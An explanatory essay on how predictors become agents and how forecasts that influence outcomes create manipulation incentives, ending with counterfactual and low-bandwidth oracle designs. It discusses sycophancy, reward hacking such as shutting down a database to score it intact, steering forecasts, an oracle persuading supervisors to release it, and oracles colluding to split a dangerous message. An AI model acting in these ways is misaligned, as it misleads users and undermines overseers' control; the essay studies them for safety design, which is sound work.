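A language model starts out as a predictor. Engineers use supervised learning to train it on a large collection of text to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It could serve as the alerting monitor by flagging improbable lines in the network's log.

To produce text, a program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose the text is a chat in which an analyst has just noticed the traffic from server 12. A likely continuation is whatever an analyst would write next, such as a command to disconnect the server. The program picks each token by its probability, regardless of its effect on the network. But people wrote much of the training text while pursuing goals, so the command tends to serve the goal of the person the model imitates.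 If the text opens as the intruder's notes, the same model continues with the intruder's next move.

Gwern thought the idea that a tool might behave like an agent was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could imitate one. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* treats such imitation as one route to implicit agency, meaning goals that the designers did not intend. Whether such a model can also acquire stable goals of its own is an empirical question.

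An untuned model is hard to direct. If an analyst types "Check whether server 12 is leaking data", it may continue with three more requests, as though completing a to-do list. Instruction tuning fixes this by continuing the same supervised training on new examples, which pair an instruction with a good response. A commenter in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* says this training lets a model respond properly without special prompting, but that the model would still carry out dangerous requests. Whether it does depends on the examples, which can include refusals.

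### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Writing good responses is slow, and people can often recognise a good response that they wouldn't have written. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of responses from the model. Engineers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each response a score *r* such that the probability of a rater preferring response A to response B is

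1/(1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

This formula is the logistic function again, and the reward model is itself a predictor. If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that raters will prefer A about 73% of the time.

The policy gradient then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. To keep the model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, training subtracts a penalty equal to a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. The best balance between score and penalty multiplies each response's old probability by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is its score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β at 0.5, scoring one point more than another response multiplies a response's odds against it by about 7.4. Suppose the model used to answer "It's a routine backup" one time in five, and "It's probably a backup, but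 I couldn't check the address" the other four times. If the confident answer scores one point more, the model will give it about 65% of the time at the best balance.

The answer has changed only because of the raters' expected reaction. The network is no safer, and the transfer is no more likely to be a backup. Gwern reports that raters are easily fooled by text that is fluent but wrong, or that would take extensive research to check. LawZero argues that training a model to please people makes it "care" about the consequences of its outputs, in the minimal sense that they influence what it outputs, and that sycophancy is one result. The reward model weakens this connection to consequences somewhat, because it scores the text without any information about what a user does next. But the raters' approval is still an effect of the text, and training a model to win approval is different from training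 it to be right.

### Reinforcement learning on tasks

For some tasks, engineers can base the reward on the result. A program can check whether code passes its tests or whether a proof is valid. For the network monitor, engineers could build a simulated company, let a simulated intruder in, and give a reward of 1 if the customer database is intact an hour later.

Suppose analysts in the training text disconnected a compromised server 60% of the time and restarted it 40% of the time. Text prediction teaches the model to reproduce these proportions, including any mistakes the analysts made. If disconnecting protects the database in 90% of simulated attacks and restarting protects it in 20%, policy gradient training then makes disconnecting more and more probable, until the model hardly ever restarts a server.

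An attack may take hundreds of commands to deal with, and the reward comes only at the end. The simplest update applies it to every output in the attempt:

Δθ = η *R* Σ ∇ ln π(*a*ₜ | *x*ₜ),

where *t* numbers the steps. A pointless command in a successful attempt becomes more probable too, and it takes many attempts for the useful commands to pull ahead. The model can also learn things that nobody had in mind. An intact database that no customer can reach earns the full reward, so shutting the database down is an excellent strategy unless the engineers also reward keeping it available.

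### A scaffold with tools and memory

None of this training lets the model touch the company's real network. For that, the engineers write a scaffold that runs a loop:

1. The code sends the model its assignment, a description of its tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes a command, such as one that lists the connections of server 12.
3. The code runs the command and adds the result to the record.
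4. The code calls the model again, until the model writes that it has finished or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

Memory can be as simple as a file where the model writes notes for later runs, which lets it continue an investigation over several days. The tools determine what the model can affect. An email tool would let it question the server's owner, but also report a suspected thief to the police. Language models have reported apparent wrongdoing in simulated tests.

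| Step | What training rewards | Added affordances | Added goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | Accuracy on a fixed record | Probabilities | None from the training signal |
| Sampling | No training | Text that people may act on | That of whomever the text imitates |
| Instruction tuning | Accuracy on written examples | None | The user's request sets the goal more reliably |
| Human feedback | Predicted approval by raters | None | Responses favour the raters' approval |
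| Training on tasks | Measured success | Commands in a test environment | Actions favour states that count as success |
| Scaffold | No training | Whatever the tools can do | The system can pursue a goal over many steps and correct its mistakes |

In the language-model version of the monitor, training first selects outputs for their effects during reinforcement learning from human feedback, when the relevant effect is a rater's approval. Training on tasks then selects outputs for their effects on a simulated network. Engineers don't have to follow this order, and they often train a model on tasks inside the scaffold it will later use. They can also put an untuned text predictor straight into a scaffold. It could then take every action available to the investigating monitor, but its commands would only imitate what somebody might type.

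The scaffold can also contain the planner. The code would query a predictor for the probability of each outcome under each plan, apply a utility function that anyone can read, and run the best plan. As in LawZero's design, the agency would be in the code, not the predictor.

### Why tools may lose to agents

Gwern argues that competition will prevent companies from stopping early in this list and keeping people in charge of every action, because agents act faster and learn better than tools.

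The argument about speed rests on Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. Suppose the model investigates an alert in one minute and the analyst needs nine minutes to check and approve its recommendation. An infinitely fast model would cut the total from ten minutes to nine, while removing the analyst would cut it to one. The temptation to remove the analyst also grows as the model improves, because the analyst has fewer errors left to catch. Gwern gives the example of chess played by teams of people and programs. The human partners helped a great deal at first, but from around 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

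He argues that a system can learn from fewer examples if it chooses them. Suppose every transfer above a certain size is a theft, every smaller one is harmless, and a monitor has to learn the threshold from labelled transfers. Locating the threshold to within a thousandth of the possible range takes around a thousand labels if the transfers are picked at random. If the monitor can choose which transfers to have labelled, it can start in the middle and halve the remaining range each time, so ten labels are enough. Real data are noisier than this, and the savings are usually smaller.

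A system that acts also encounters situations that experts avoid. Gwern mentions Go programs trained only on human games, which could have serious difficulty with "ladders", a pattern of moves so bad when it fails that no human in the record would play it out. A monitor trained only on the work of competent analysts would have the same problem after its first bad command, because its training data would contain few examples of the situation that command created. Errors then compound, and their total can grow with the square of the number of steps.

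He adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except report. He acknowledges that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when it shouldn't act. The argument is also only about performance. A company that would be held responsible for a deleted database may prefer a system that performs slightly worse but can't delete anything.

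Much of the evidence about learning concerns choices inside the computation. Gwern counts choosing which parts of an image to process, how long to compute and which examples to train on as actions. Such choices clearly improve predictors, but attending to one corner of an image doesn't make a network favour any state of the outside world. Asking an analyst to label a transfer comes closer to acting on the world, since it takes up her time, but a predictor could do that without any other power to act. The most direct support for Gwern's conclusion comes from systems that had to act to get their data at all, such as a robot arm that would almost never grip anything by moving at random.

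### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler starts from what people want AI to do, such as drive a car, prove a theorem or care for a patient. Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. No single service needs every skill. Meeting a general demand for AI requires a general ability to develop new services, and AI systems can increasingly do that development. Drexler therefore sees little reason to build one self-modifying agent with artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to learn and do more or less anything a person can.

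Many of the services Drexler describes are agents, so his proposal is not a defence of Karnofsky's tools. For example, a service that removes one intruder within an hour, with access to three servers, would be an agent. Drexler expects training to keep such systems on their task, since modelling anything else wastes time. For a larger project such as cancer research, he proposes separate systems for modelling, experimenting and allocating money, with people overseeing the work as law and ethics already require.

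He accepts the argument from speed for what he calls tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares. Strategic decisions leave more time, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options. A person under pressure could choose one in seconds. The monitor might cut a connection by itself but leave the analyst to decide whether to take the whole company offline.

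Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that people will probably build AGI unless somebody actively prevents it, and that connected services might start to behave like an agent nobody designed. Since he and Gwern both expect agents to be common, they differ in practice mainly on how much freedom people will give agents.

### What companies deployed in 2025

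Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners about how they use the agents they build (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). Of those surveyed, 86 had systems in production or pilot use. Among practitioners who had compared an agent with ordinary software or human work for the same purpose, 83% preferred the agent. That fits Gwern's prediction, although people who have already built and deployed an agent are likely to think well of it.

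Most of these agents had little freedom. According to Pan and colleagues, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 cases studied through interviews, developers set the sequence of tasks in advance. One system prepares requests for insurance approval by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing medical necessity and identifying risks, always in that order. Only one system explored without such constraints, and it did so in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes do no damage.

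Some of them would hardly count as agents in Karnofsky's terms. One investigates faults in live computer systems and writes bug reports, but it has read-only access, so engineers make all the changes. Another recommends repairs that engineers then carry out. The 83% is therefore weaker evidence against tools than it first appears.

Speed mattered less than one might expect from Amdahl's law. Two-thirds of the deployed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and teams told Pan and colleagues that agents this slow still outperformed people working alone by a factor of ten. The pressure to remove the human check may come later, once the check is the largest remaining delay.

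The survey provides little evidence about whether agents learn better. Only one of the 20 teams used a model trained with reinforcement learning for its own application, and 14 used models without modifying them. But ten teams named models from Anthropic or OpenAI, and those companies had already trained the models with reinforcement learning.

Short limits on autonomy seem to support Drexler's view, but *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) attributes them to models that are not yet reliable enough to work alone for long. If so, companies will relax the limits as models improve. Pan and colleagues also found reliability to be the main difficulty in development, but they think human involvement could last as a deliberate design principle. Their figures come from one period and mostly from their own professional networks, and they caution against treating the figures as fixed estimates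 of how common each practice is. Repeating the survey with more reliable models would test the two explanations better than the current figures can.

Products on general sale already allow more freedom. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. It rated their autonomy on a scale from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes. The five agents that operate a web browser reached levels 4 and 5, and two of them gave users no easy way to intervene once a task had begun. Other products required approval only for risky steps, such as logging in or paying.

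Business platforms split the work in a way that resembles Drexler's distinction between strategy and tactics. A person sets up the triggers, permitted actions and guardrails, often with help from AI. Six of the 30 products could then run without human involvement when an event such as a new email triggered them. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30, even though those four act autonomously.

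The index can't show that agents are displacing tools, because it includes only products with at least intermediate autonomy. It also doesn't show how agents behave with open-ended goals, which worry Drexler most. He singles out agents built to maximise money as a particularly difficult problem. Staufer and colleagues give "make money" as an example of the high-level objectives an agent should be able to pursue, but in practice a product met that requirement if it could take a high-level task without step-by-step instructions and reliably make three tool calls on its own.

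## When a prediction changes what it predicts

A system without tools or a planner can still affect the world, because people act on its output. If the scoring monitor gives server 12 a high chance of attack and the analysts then guard it closely, the intruder may pick another server. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it describes. In one of the paper's examples, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, charges a high interest rate and so makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself false, as when drivers read that a road will be clear, switch to it and cause a jam.

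Social scientists recognized this problem long before machine learning. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because people would act on any forecast with enough authority and change the outcome. Twenty years later, the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" and illustrated it with a run on a healthy bank.

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied to Morgenstern in 1954. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a short version of the argument. Let *R*(*p*) be the probability of an event after someone publishes the forecast *p*. The forecast is self-consistent, meaning still correct after people have reacted to it, if *R*(*p*) = *p*. Since *R*(0) can't be below 0 and *R*(1) can't be above 1, the graph of *R* must meet the line *y* = *p*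 somewhere if *R* is continuous, so at least one self-consistent forecast exists.

If the real chance of an event doesn't vary continuously with the published forecast, there may be no accurate forecast to publish. Suppose a central bank guarantees all deposits whenever the published chance of a bank run reaches 50%, and otherwise does nothing. The real chance of a run is 10% with the guarantee and 70% without it. Every forecast below 50% is then too low, and every forecast of 50% or more is too high.

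Perdomo and colleagues extended the idea from single forecasts to trained models. Let *D*(θ) be the distribution of events that results when people act on the predictions of a model with weights θ. The model is performatively stable if no other weights would have a lower loss on *D*(θ). It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on its own *D*(θ). The two standards coincide in ordinary supervised learning, where *D* is the same for every θ, but they usually differ when predictions are performative.

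### A forecast of a bank run

Suppose a newspaper's AI forecasts whether depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. If nobody reads the forecast, the probability of a run is 0.3. If people read a forecast *p*, the probability becomes 0.3 + 0.5*p*, because a higher forecast frightens more depositors.

The self-consistent forecast solves *p* = 0.3 + 0.5*p*, which gives 0.6. The expected logarithmic loss of any published forecast is

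*L*(*p*) = −(0.3 + 0.5*p*) ln *p* − (0.7 − 0.5*p*) ln(1 − *p*).

| Forecast | Probability of a run | Expected log loss | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, unread | 0.30 | 0.611 | 0.210 |
| 0.3, published | 0.45 | 0.738 | 0.270 |
| 0.6, published | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.240 |
| 0.82, published | 0.71 | 0.638 | 0.218 |
| 1, published | 0.80 | Infinite | 0.200 |

The AI gets its lowest log loss by forecasting a probability of about 0.82, but the run then happens only 71% of the time. Scoring the AI on what actually happens therefore rewards it for reporting a probability 11 percentage points too high, and for making the run more likely than the self-consistent forecast would.

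The slope of *L* shows why. Writing *q* for 0.3 + 0.5*p*, it is

(*p* − *q*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.5 ln((1 − *p*)/*p*).

The left-hand term measures inaccuracy and is zero at the self-consistent forecast. The right-hand term comes from the forecast's effect on depositors. At 0.6 it equals −0.20, so a slightly higher forecast has a lower loss. A nearly certain run is easier to predict than one that is about as likely as not, and the AI can make a run nearly certain through its forecast.

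Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of lowering the loss "learning" and "steering." Learning means predicting better under current conditions, and steering means moving conditions to where prediction is easier. If depositors didn't react, replacing a forecast of 0.6 with 0.82 would raise the newspaper's loss from 0.673 to 0.805. Their reaction lowers it by 0.167, to 0.638, so all the improvement comes from steering.

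Squared error does even worse in this example. Its expected value simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1*p*, which is lowest at *p* = 1, so the best report is that a run is certain.

Self-consistency does not guarantee a good result either. The forecast of 0.6 is accurate, but publishing it has doubled the chance of a run. Depositors would be better off if the newspaper printed nothing, and neither loss function reflects that.

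### Can a better scoring rule prevent this?

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) asked whether some other proper scoring rule would make the self-consistent forecast the best one. They assume a forecaster, human or AI, who knows how people will react and reports whatever maximises the expected score. For every strictly proper rule, they constructed a case where exactly one forecast is self-consistent but a different report scores higher. They also showed that such cases are typical. If the reaction curve is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth family, the probability that the best report is self-consistent is zero, leaving aside reports of complete certainty.

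The size of the error depends on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin shows this for squared error. When the forecast for heads is ½ + θ, the coin lands heads with probability ½ + μ + εθ, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The self-consistent θ is μ/(1 − ε), and the loss-minimising θ is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both at 0.1, the two forecasts are 61.1% and 62.5%, a difference few readers would care about. The bank run is the same problem with ε at 0.5, where 1 − 2ε is zero and the loss-minimising forecast is as high as possible.

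For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found that if the forecaster's influence has a known limit, some scoring rules bring the best report as close as desired to the probability that results from it. But these rules reward accuracy extremely unevenly. A human expert might stand to gain millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2, and an AI trained this way could become much worse at predicting probabilities near 1/2. The researchers prove that every rule with this guarantee has the same defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule gives the guarantee.

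To see how large the errors might be, researchers simulated 1,000 random worlds with five possible outcomes, whose probabilities depended linearly on the forecast. In the 948 runs that finished, the best report differed by an average of 0.10 from the probabilities it produced and 0.15 from the self-consistent forecast, measured as the straight-line distance between lists of five probabilities. Nobody knows how closely real audiences resemble these toy worlds, but the result suggests that the bank run isn't a contrived exception.

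A forecaster who doesn't know the reaction curve, or doesn't use it, may behave differently. Suppose the newspaper first publishes a prediction of 0.3, sees runs at 45% of similar banks, retrains the AI on those outcomes and publishes 0.45. The next two rounds give 0.525 and 0.5625, and each round halves the remaining distance to 0.6. Retraining never approaches 0.82, because each round treats the latest outcomes as fixed and doesn't reward the AI for having changed them.

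Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved enough and small changes to the model have small enough effects on the data. Otherwise, retraining may never converge. For example, suppose the chance of a traffic jam is 1 − *p* after a forecast of *p*. A traffic service that starts with a forecast of 0.2 and keeps retraining on the results will alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever, even though a forecast of 0.5 would match the actual chance of a jam.

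The same loss function can lead to an honest forecast or a manipulative one, depending on whether training takes the forecast's own effects into account.

### Several self-consistent answers

Another limitation of retraining is that there may be more than one self-consistent forecast to converge to. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. Answers of 0.1 and 0.9 would both turn out correct, because the first would discourage people enough to lower the chance of success to 0.1 and the second would encourage them enough to raise it to 0.9. An answer of 0.8 is also self-consistent, but unstable.

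A forecast of 0.8 is unstable under retraining. With Heitzig's reaction curve, a forecast slightly below 0.8 produces an even lower success rate, and repeated retraining brings the forecast down to 0.1. A forecast slightly above 0.8 rises to 0.9. If the first forecast is 0.4, the next two are about 0.31 and 0.23, so the founder's prospects worsen with each update even though the AI only reports what its latest data support.

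Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected log loss, 0.325, because an event with a 10% chance of happening is as predictable as one with a 90% chance. An oracle that selects self-consistent forecasts only by lowest expected loss could therefore predict either the start-up's failure or its success. Oesterheld and colleagues give a similar example about a bank run, with self-consistent forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, where the tie is between a calm week and a probable collapse.

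Whatever breaks the tie decides what happens to the company. It could be the random numbers that set the initial weights, in which case the outcome is arbitrary but nothing has aimed for it. It could also be a rule the system has learned, and Heitzig worries that a capable system could use such a rule to bring about outcomes it favours. On this view, the danger is the system's freedom to choose. Influence itself is harmless, since people consult an oracle to be influenced by its answer. Heitzig proposes a set of values that a fixed rule determines, which is one of several designs meant to remove that freedom or the reward for using it.

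The bank-run calculation suggests that this understates the influence of forecasts, because a forecast with only one self-consistent value can still double the chance of a disaster. But Heitzig is right that the start-up case adds something, because an oracle can answer the founder's question with perfect honesty and still decide whether she succeeds, whereas in the bank run honesty determines the answer.

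If the oracle's report doesn't have to be self-consistent, the tie disappears. On Heitzig's curve, a report of about 0.975 gives the lowest log loss, but the start-up then succeeds only 94% of the time, so the oracle overstates its chances. The preference for success comes entirely from the shape of the curve, and a different curve could just as easily produce a preference for failure.

### When training reveals an incentive

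Whether a learning algorithm will exploit its influence is partly an experimental question. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that change the distribution of their own future inputs. They say an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner that would learn the behaviour given unlimited capacity and experience, and hidden from one that wouldn't. A learner may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive, for instance because it lacks the capacity to find the behaviour.

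They built two deliberately simple tests in which any learner that can find the incentive should pursue it.

- **Prediction.** A learner predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable on the next step. The learner can thus accept a larger error now to make its next task easier.
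- **Reward.** An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns it half a point more now but costs it a whole point on the next step. The researchers trained it to care only about the current reward, so it should always defect.

With ordinary gradient training, learners passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, a common method for tuning learning algorithms. It trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, learners often failed both tests, giving up present performance to make their later tasks easier. The measure of performance was the same, but the added selection step compared learners after their earlier outputs had taken effect, so those that had improved their own circumstances were more likely to be kept and copied.

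Some failures occurred even when selection took place after every step, so longer time horizons weren't the only cause. A learner that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so it tends to be in a good position, and selection rewards its current policy for the benefits of that earlier cooperation. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, can make a similar mistake without any population. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, though only when the researchers started it from specially chosen conditions.

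Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article to one type of user increased that type's interest in the topic, and users became more likely to return if they liked what they saw. The recommender was trained to predict clicks. Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users more. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders from population-based training had caused more change than ordinary ones with the same accuracy. Below 60%, they had caused less, which suggests that only fairly competent learners could exploit the incentive.

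The simulation shows that the choice of training method can affect how far a system exploits its effects on users. The researchers built those effects in, so the simulation isn't evidence of how much real recommenders change their users.

Their remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each one's investment benefits the learner that replaces it. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in the two tests, except with small populations and very frequent selection, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. Context swapping did not noticeably change the recommender's effect on users. It wouldn't help with the bank run either, because that forecast affects the event it is scored on, which leaves no time to move the forecaster elsewhere.

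An editor could create the same selection pressure without any special algorithm. Suppose she assigns a different forecasting program to each of ten towns, each with its own bank, and after a year keeps the program with the lowest log loss. If every town reacts as in the bank-run example, a program that publishes 0.82 will tend to beat one that publishes 0.6. The winner needn't model depositors or plan anything. Its outputs favour a world in which runs are more common, so it has some goal-directedness, but this came from the editor's selection rather than its own reasoning.

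### Influence without pursuit

A prediction can also do damage when nothing in the system or its training favours the result. Krueger and colleagues mention a model that gave asthmatic patients a lower risk from pneumonia than other patients. The asthmatic patients had done better because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital relied on the model and treated them less aggressively, it would remove the reason for their low risk. The model's predictions would then become less accurate, so the model would not benefit from the change.

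Predictive policing shows how this effect can build up over time. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed software that uses past incidents, including those officers discover on patrol, to decide where to send police. They modelled it as an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two areas. Each day the program draws a ball at random, sends an officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the program adds another ball of the same colour.

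Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B. The right share of patrols for B, by the paper's standard of policing in proportion to crime, is 11/21, or about 52%. But if B's current share of the balls is *x*, its expected share of new balls is

0.11*x* / (0.11*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*)),

which is greater than *x* whenever *x* is between 0 and 1. At 52% it is already about 55%. B's share therefore keeps growing, and Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run the program sends every patrol there. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the final split is random, and its probabilities depend only on how many balls of each colour the urn contained at the start.

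They repeated the exercise with data from Oakland, California, for the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents. According to estimates of actual drug use, the busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the urn model converged to sending it 100%. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. PredPol, a commercial program then in use in Los Angeles and other cities, fluctuated wildly in simulation and didn't settle at the correct rate.

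Nothing in this loop pursues a goal. The program allocates patrols in proportion to the incidents it counts, without comparing what would happen under different allocations. Neither the program nor any process that trains it favours concentrated policing for making incidents easier to predict. By contrast, when Krueger and colleagues removed the benefit of influence in their two tests, the learners' behaviour changed, which is evidence that the benefit had shaped it.

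The loop does reach a self-consistent forecast, of a sort. Once every patrol goes to area B, officers discover crimes only there, as the program predicted, even though people also commit crimes elsewhere. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more formally that predictors can actively shape their data and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. A predictor's good record on data it has influenced is therefore poor evidence that it has left the world unchanged, or even that it has described the world correctly.

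Ensign and colleagues' correction changes only the data. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the program discards 90% of the incidents that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. The two areas then contribute to the urn in proportion to their actual crime rates. In simulations, both the urn and PredPol moved towards the correct split. The correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, and the researchers warn that it might fail otherwise.

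The scoring monitor could have the same problem if analysts investigated only servers with high scores and retrained it on the attacks they confirmed there. Attacks on other servers would be missing from its training data. The company could fix this by also investigating a few servers at random, and a monitor that merely counts confirmed attacks would not act to prevent those investigations. If the company instead kept whichever monitor had the best record, its selection could favour monitors whose scores made attacks easier to predict. Better data alone wouldn't fix that, because the selection method would still favour monitors that influence what they predict.

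## Oracle designs that remove the reward for influence

The newspaper's AI gets its best score by forecasting a bank run at 0.82, because the score depends on what depositors do after they read the forecast. Since no proper scoring rule reliably prevents this, some researchers instead change which answers are scored or which answers a system can give. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two such designs. One scores an oracle only on answers that nobody reads, and the other restricts it to a short list of answers.

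### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They model the oracle as an arbitrarily intelligent agent that maximises its reward, and they assume that at least one possible answer would get people to release it, which would bring it the highest reward. They note that in informal role-playing experiments, the person playing the oracle often persuaded the supervisor to release it. If people simply read the answers, such an oracle will give the one that frees it. Switching it off before anyone reads the answer removes that motive, but also any reason to be accurate, because the reward no longer depends on the answer.

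The counterfactual oracle keeps the early switch-off and adds occasional tests on unread answers. For the newspaper, it would work as follows.

1. The editor asks how likely a run is next week, and the oracle writes down a probability *o*.
2. A random draw that the oracle can't influence decides whether to erase the answer. Suppose the chance of erasure is 1%.
3. If the draw spares the answer, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then does the editor read the forecast and print it.
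4. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits a week, checks a source chosen in advance to see whether there was a run, and scores the forecast.

The reward is therefore

*R* = *I*(E) × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I*(E) is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't, and *S* is a proper scoring rule. The expected reward is the probability of erasure times the expected score after an erasure. The oracle can't change the probability, and after an erasure its answer can't change *F*, because nobody has seen it. The best answer is therefore the expected value of *F* given an erasure, which is 0.3 for the bank run.

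A forecast of 0.82 would now be a mistake because its expected log loss on erased answers is 1.26, compared with 0.61 for a forecast of 0.3. In the other 99% of cases, it would cause extra runs, but the reward is 0 whatever happens. An answer that persuades the editor to release the oracle fails for the same reason, since it works only if she reads it, and by then the oracle has already received a reward of 0.

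Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Without a published forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of the original plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. For example, a company that would have earned 6 without a published forecast gets a forecast of 6 and then earns 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

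The oracle also learns slowly under this design. With a 1% chance of erasure, the newspaper has to ask roughly a hundred questions to get one training example, and each erasure leaves it without a forecast. The editor must not fill the gap by asking a second oracle. If she printed a second oracle's forecast of 0.3, the chance of a run would be 45%, so the first oracle's best answer would become 0.45. Users also have to be able to measure the outcome. An oracle can give useful answers about whether a medical treatment works only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure.

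*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle that never actually erases its answers. The oracle uses a learned model of the world to work out which answer would score best if people saw only a blank screen, then displays that answer on a real screen. People always get a forecast, but the model has to predict how they would react to a blank screen without ever having observed such a reaction. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people got an answer to a different question. The newspaper could use weeks when it printed only a weather forecast, which gave depositors no information about the bank.

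### The design as a causal diagram

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) explains the counterfactual oracle with a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. The diagram of an ordinary question-answering system has nodes for the query, the answer, the state of the world and the reward. Arrows run from the first three to the reward, which measures whether the answer was correct. Another arrow runs from the answer to the world, because people read the answer and act on it.

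The arrow from the world to the reward gives the system an incentive to influence the world, and the arrow from the answer to the world gives it the ability. A counterfactual oracle never has both at once. The design either lets people read the answer and removes all the arrows to the reward, or erases the answer, which removes the arrow from the answer to the world.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that ordinary supervised learning on a fixed record also lacks that last arrow, because the labels don't depend on the system's answers. The counterfactual oracle extends this protection to questions whose answers aren't yet in any record.

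The diagrams assume a perfectly rational system that reasons causally, which means it considers only the effects of its answer. A system that also treated its answer as evidence might behave differently. Suppose two newspapers in the same town use identical copies of the oracle, and only one copy's answer is erased. The erased answer affects nobody, but it matches the answer the other newspaper printed. A system that took this into account would again expect 0.82 to score best. Banning second oracles would prevent this only if the ban covered every newspaper in town.

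The design also assumes that the finished system pursues the reward its designers wrote down. A system with frozen weights no longer receives any reward. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues call its utility "a kind of fiction" that is still useful for predicting what it does. If training had produced a system that favoured being released for its own sake, a reward of 0 would not discourage it.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

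People always read the low-bandwidth oracle's answers, and its reward depends on what happens afterwards. Its safety comes from a list of permitted answers that excludes any that might lead to its release. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For longer answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only answers shorter than that.

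If the list contains *n* companies and the question is which company's shares will do best next week, the reward could be

(*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1),

where *r* is the rank of the chosen company. The best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this one can answer questions that no automated system could score. For example, a funder could give it a list of research projects and ask which is most likely to succeed. The funder would then pay for the oracle's choice and one random project, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this comparison to be entirely subjective, which makes the design more flexible but also rewards the oracle for choosing whichever project will most impress the judges.

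The main drawback is how little the oracle can express. An answer chosen from a list of 1,024 carries ten bits of information, little more than one character in an ordinary text file. Such an oracle could choose among known drugs but couldn't describe a new one.

Combining short answers can defeat the purpose of limiting their length. Suppose messages of up to five bits are safe and the user needs ten, so she asks one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if she can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. Otherwise, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message and share the benefit. A single oracle could do the same over several questions, so its reward must depend only on its next answer.

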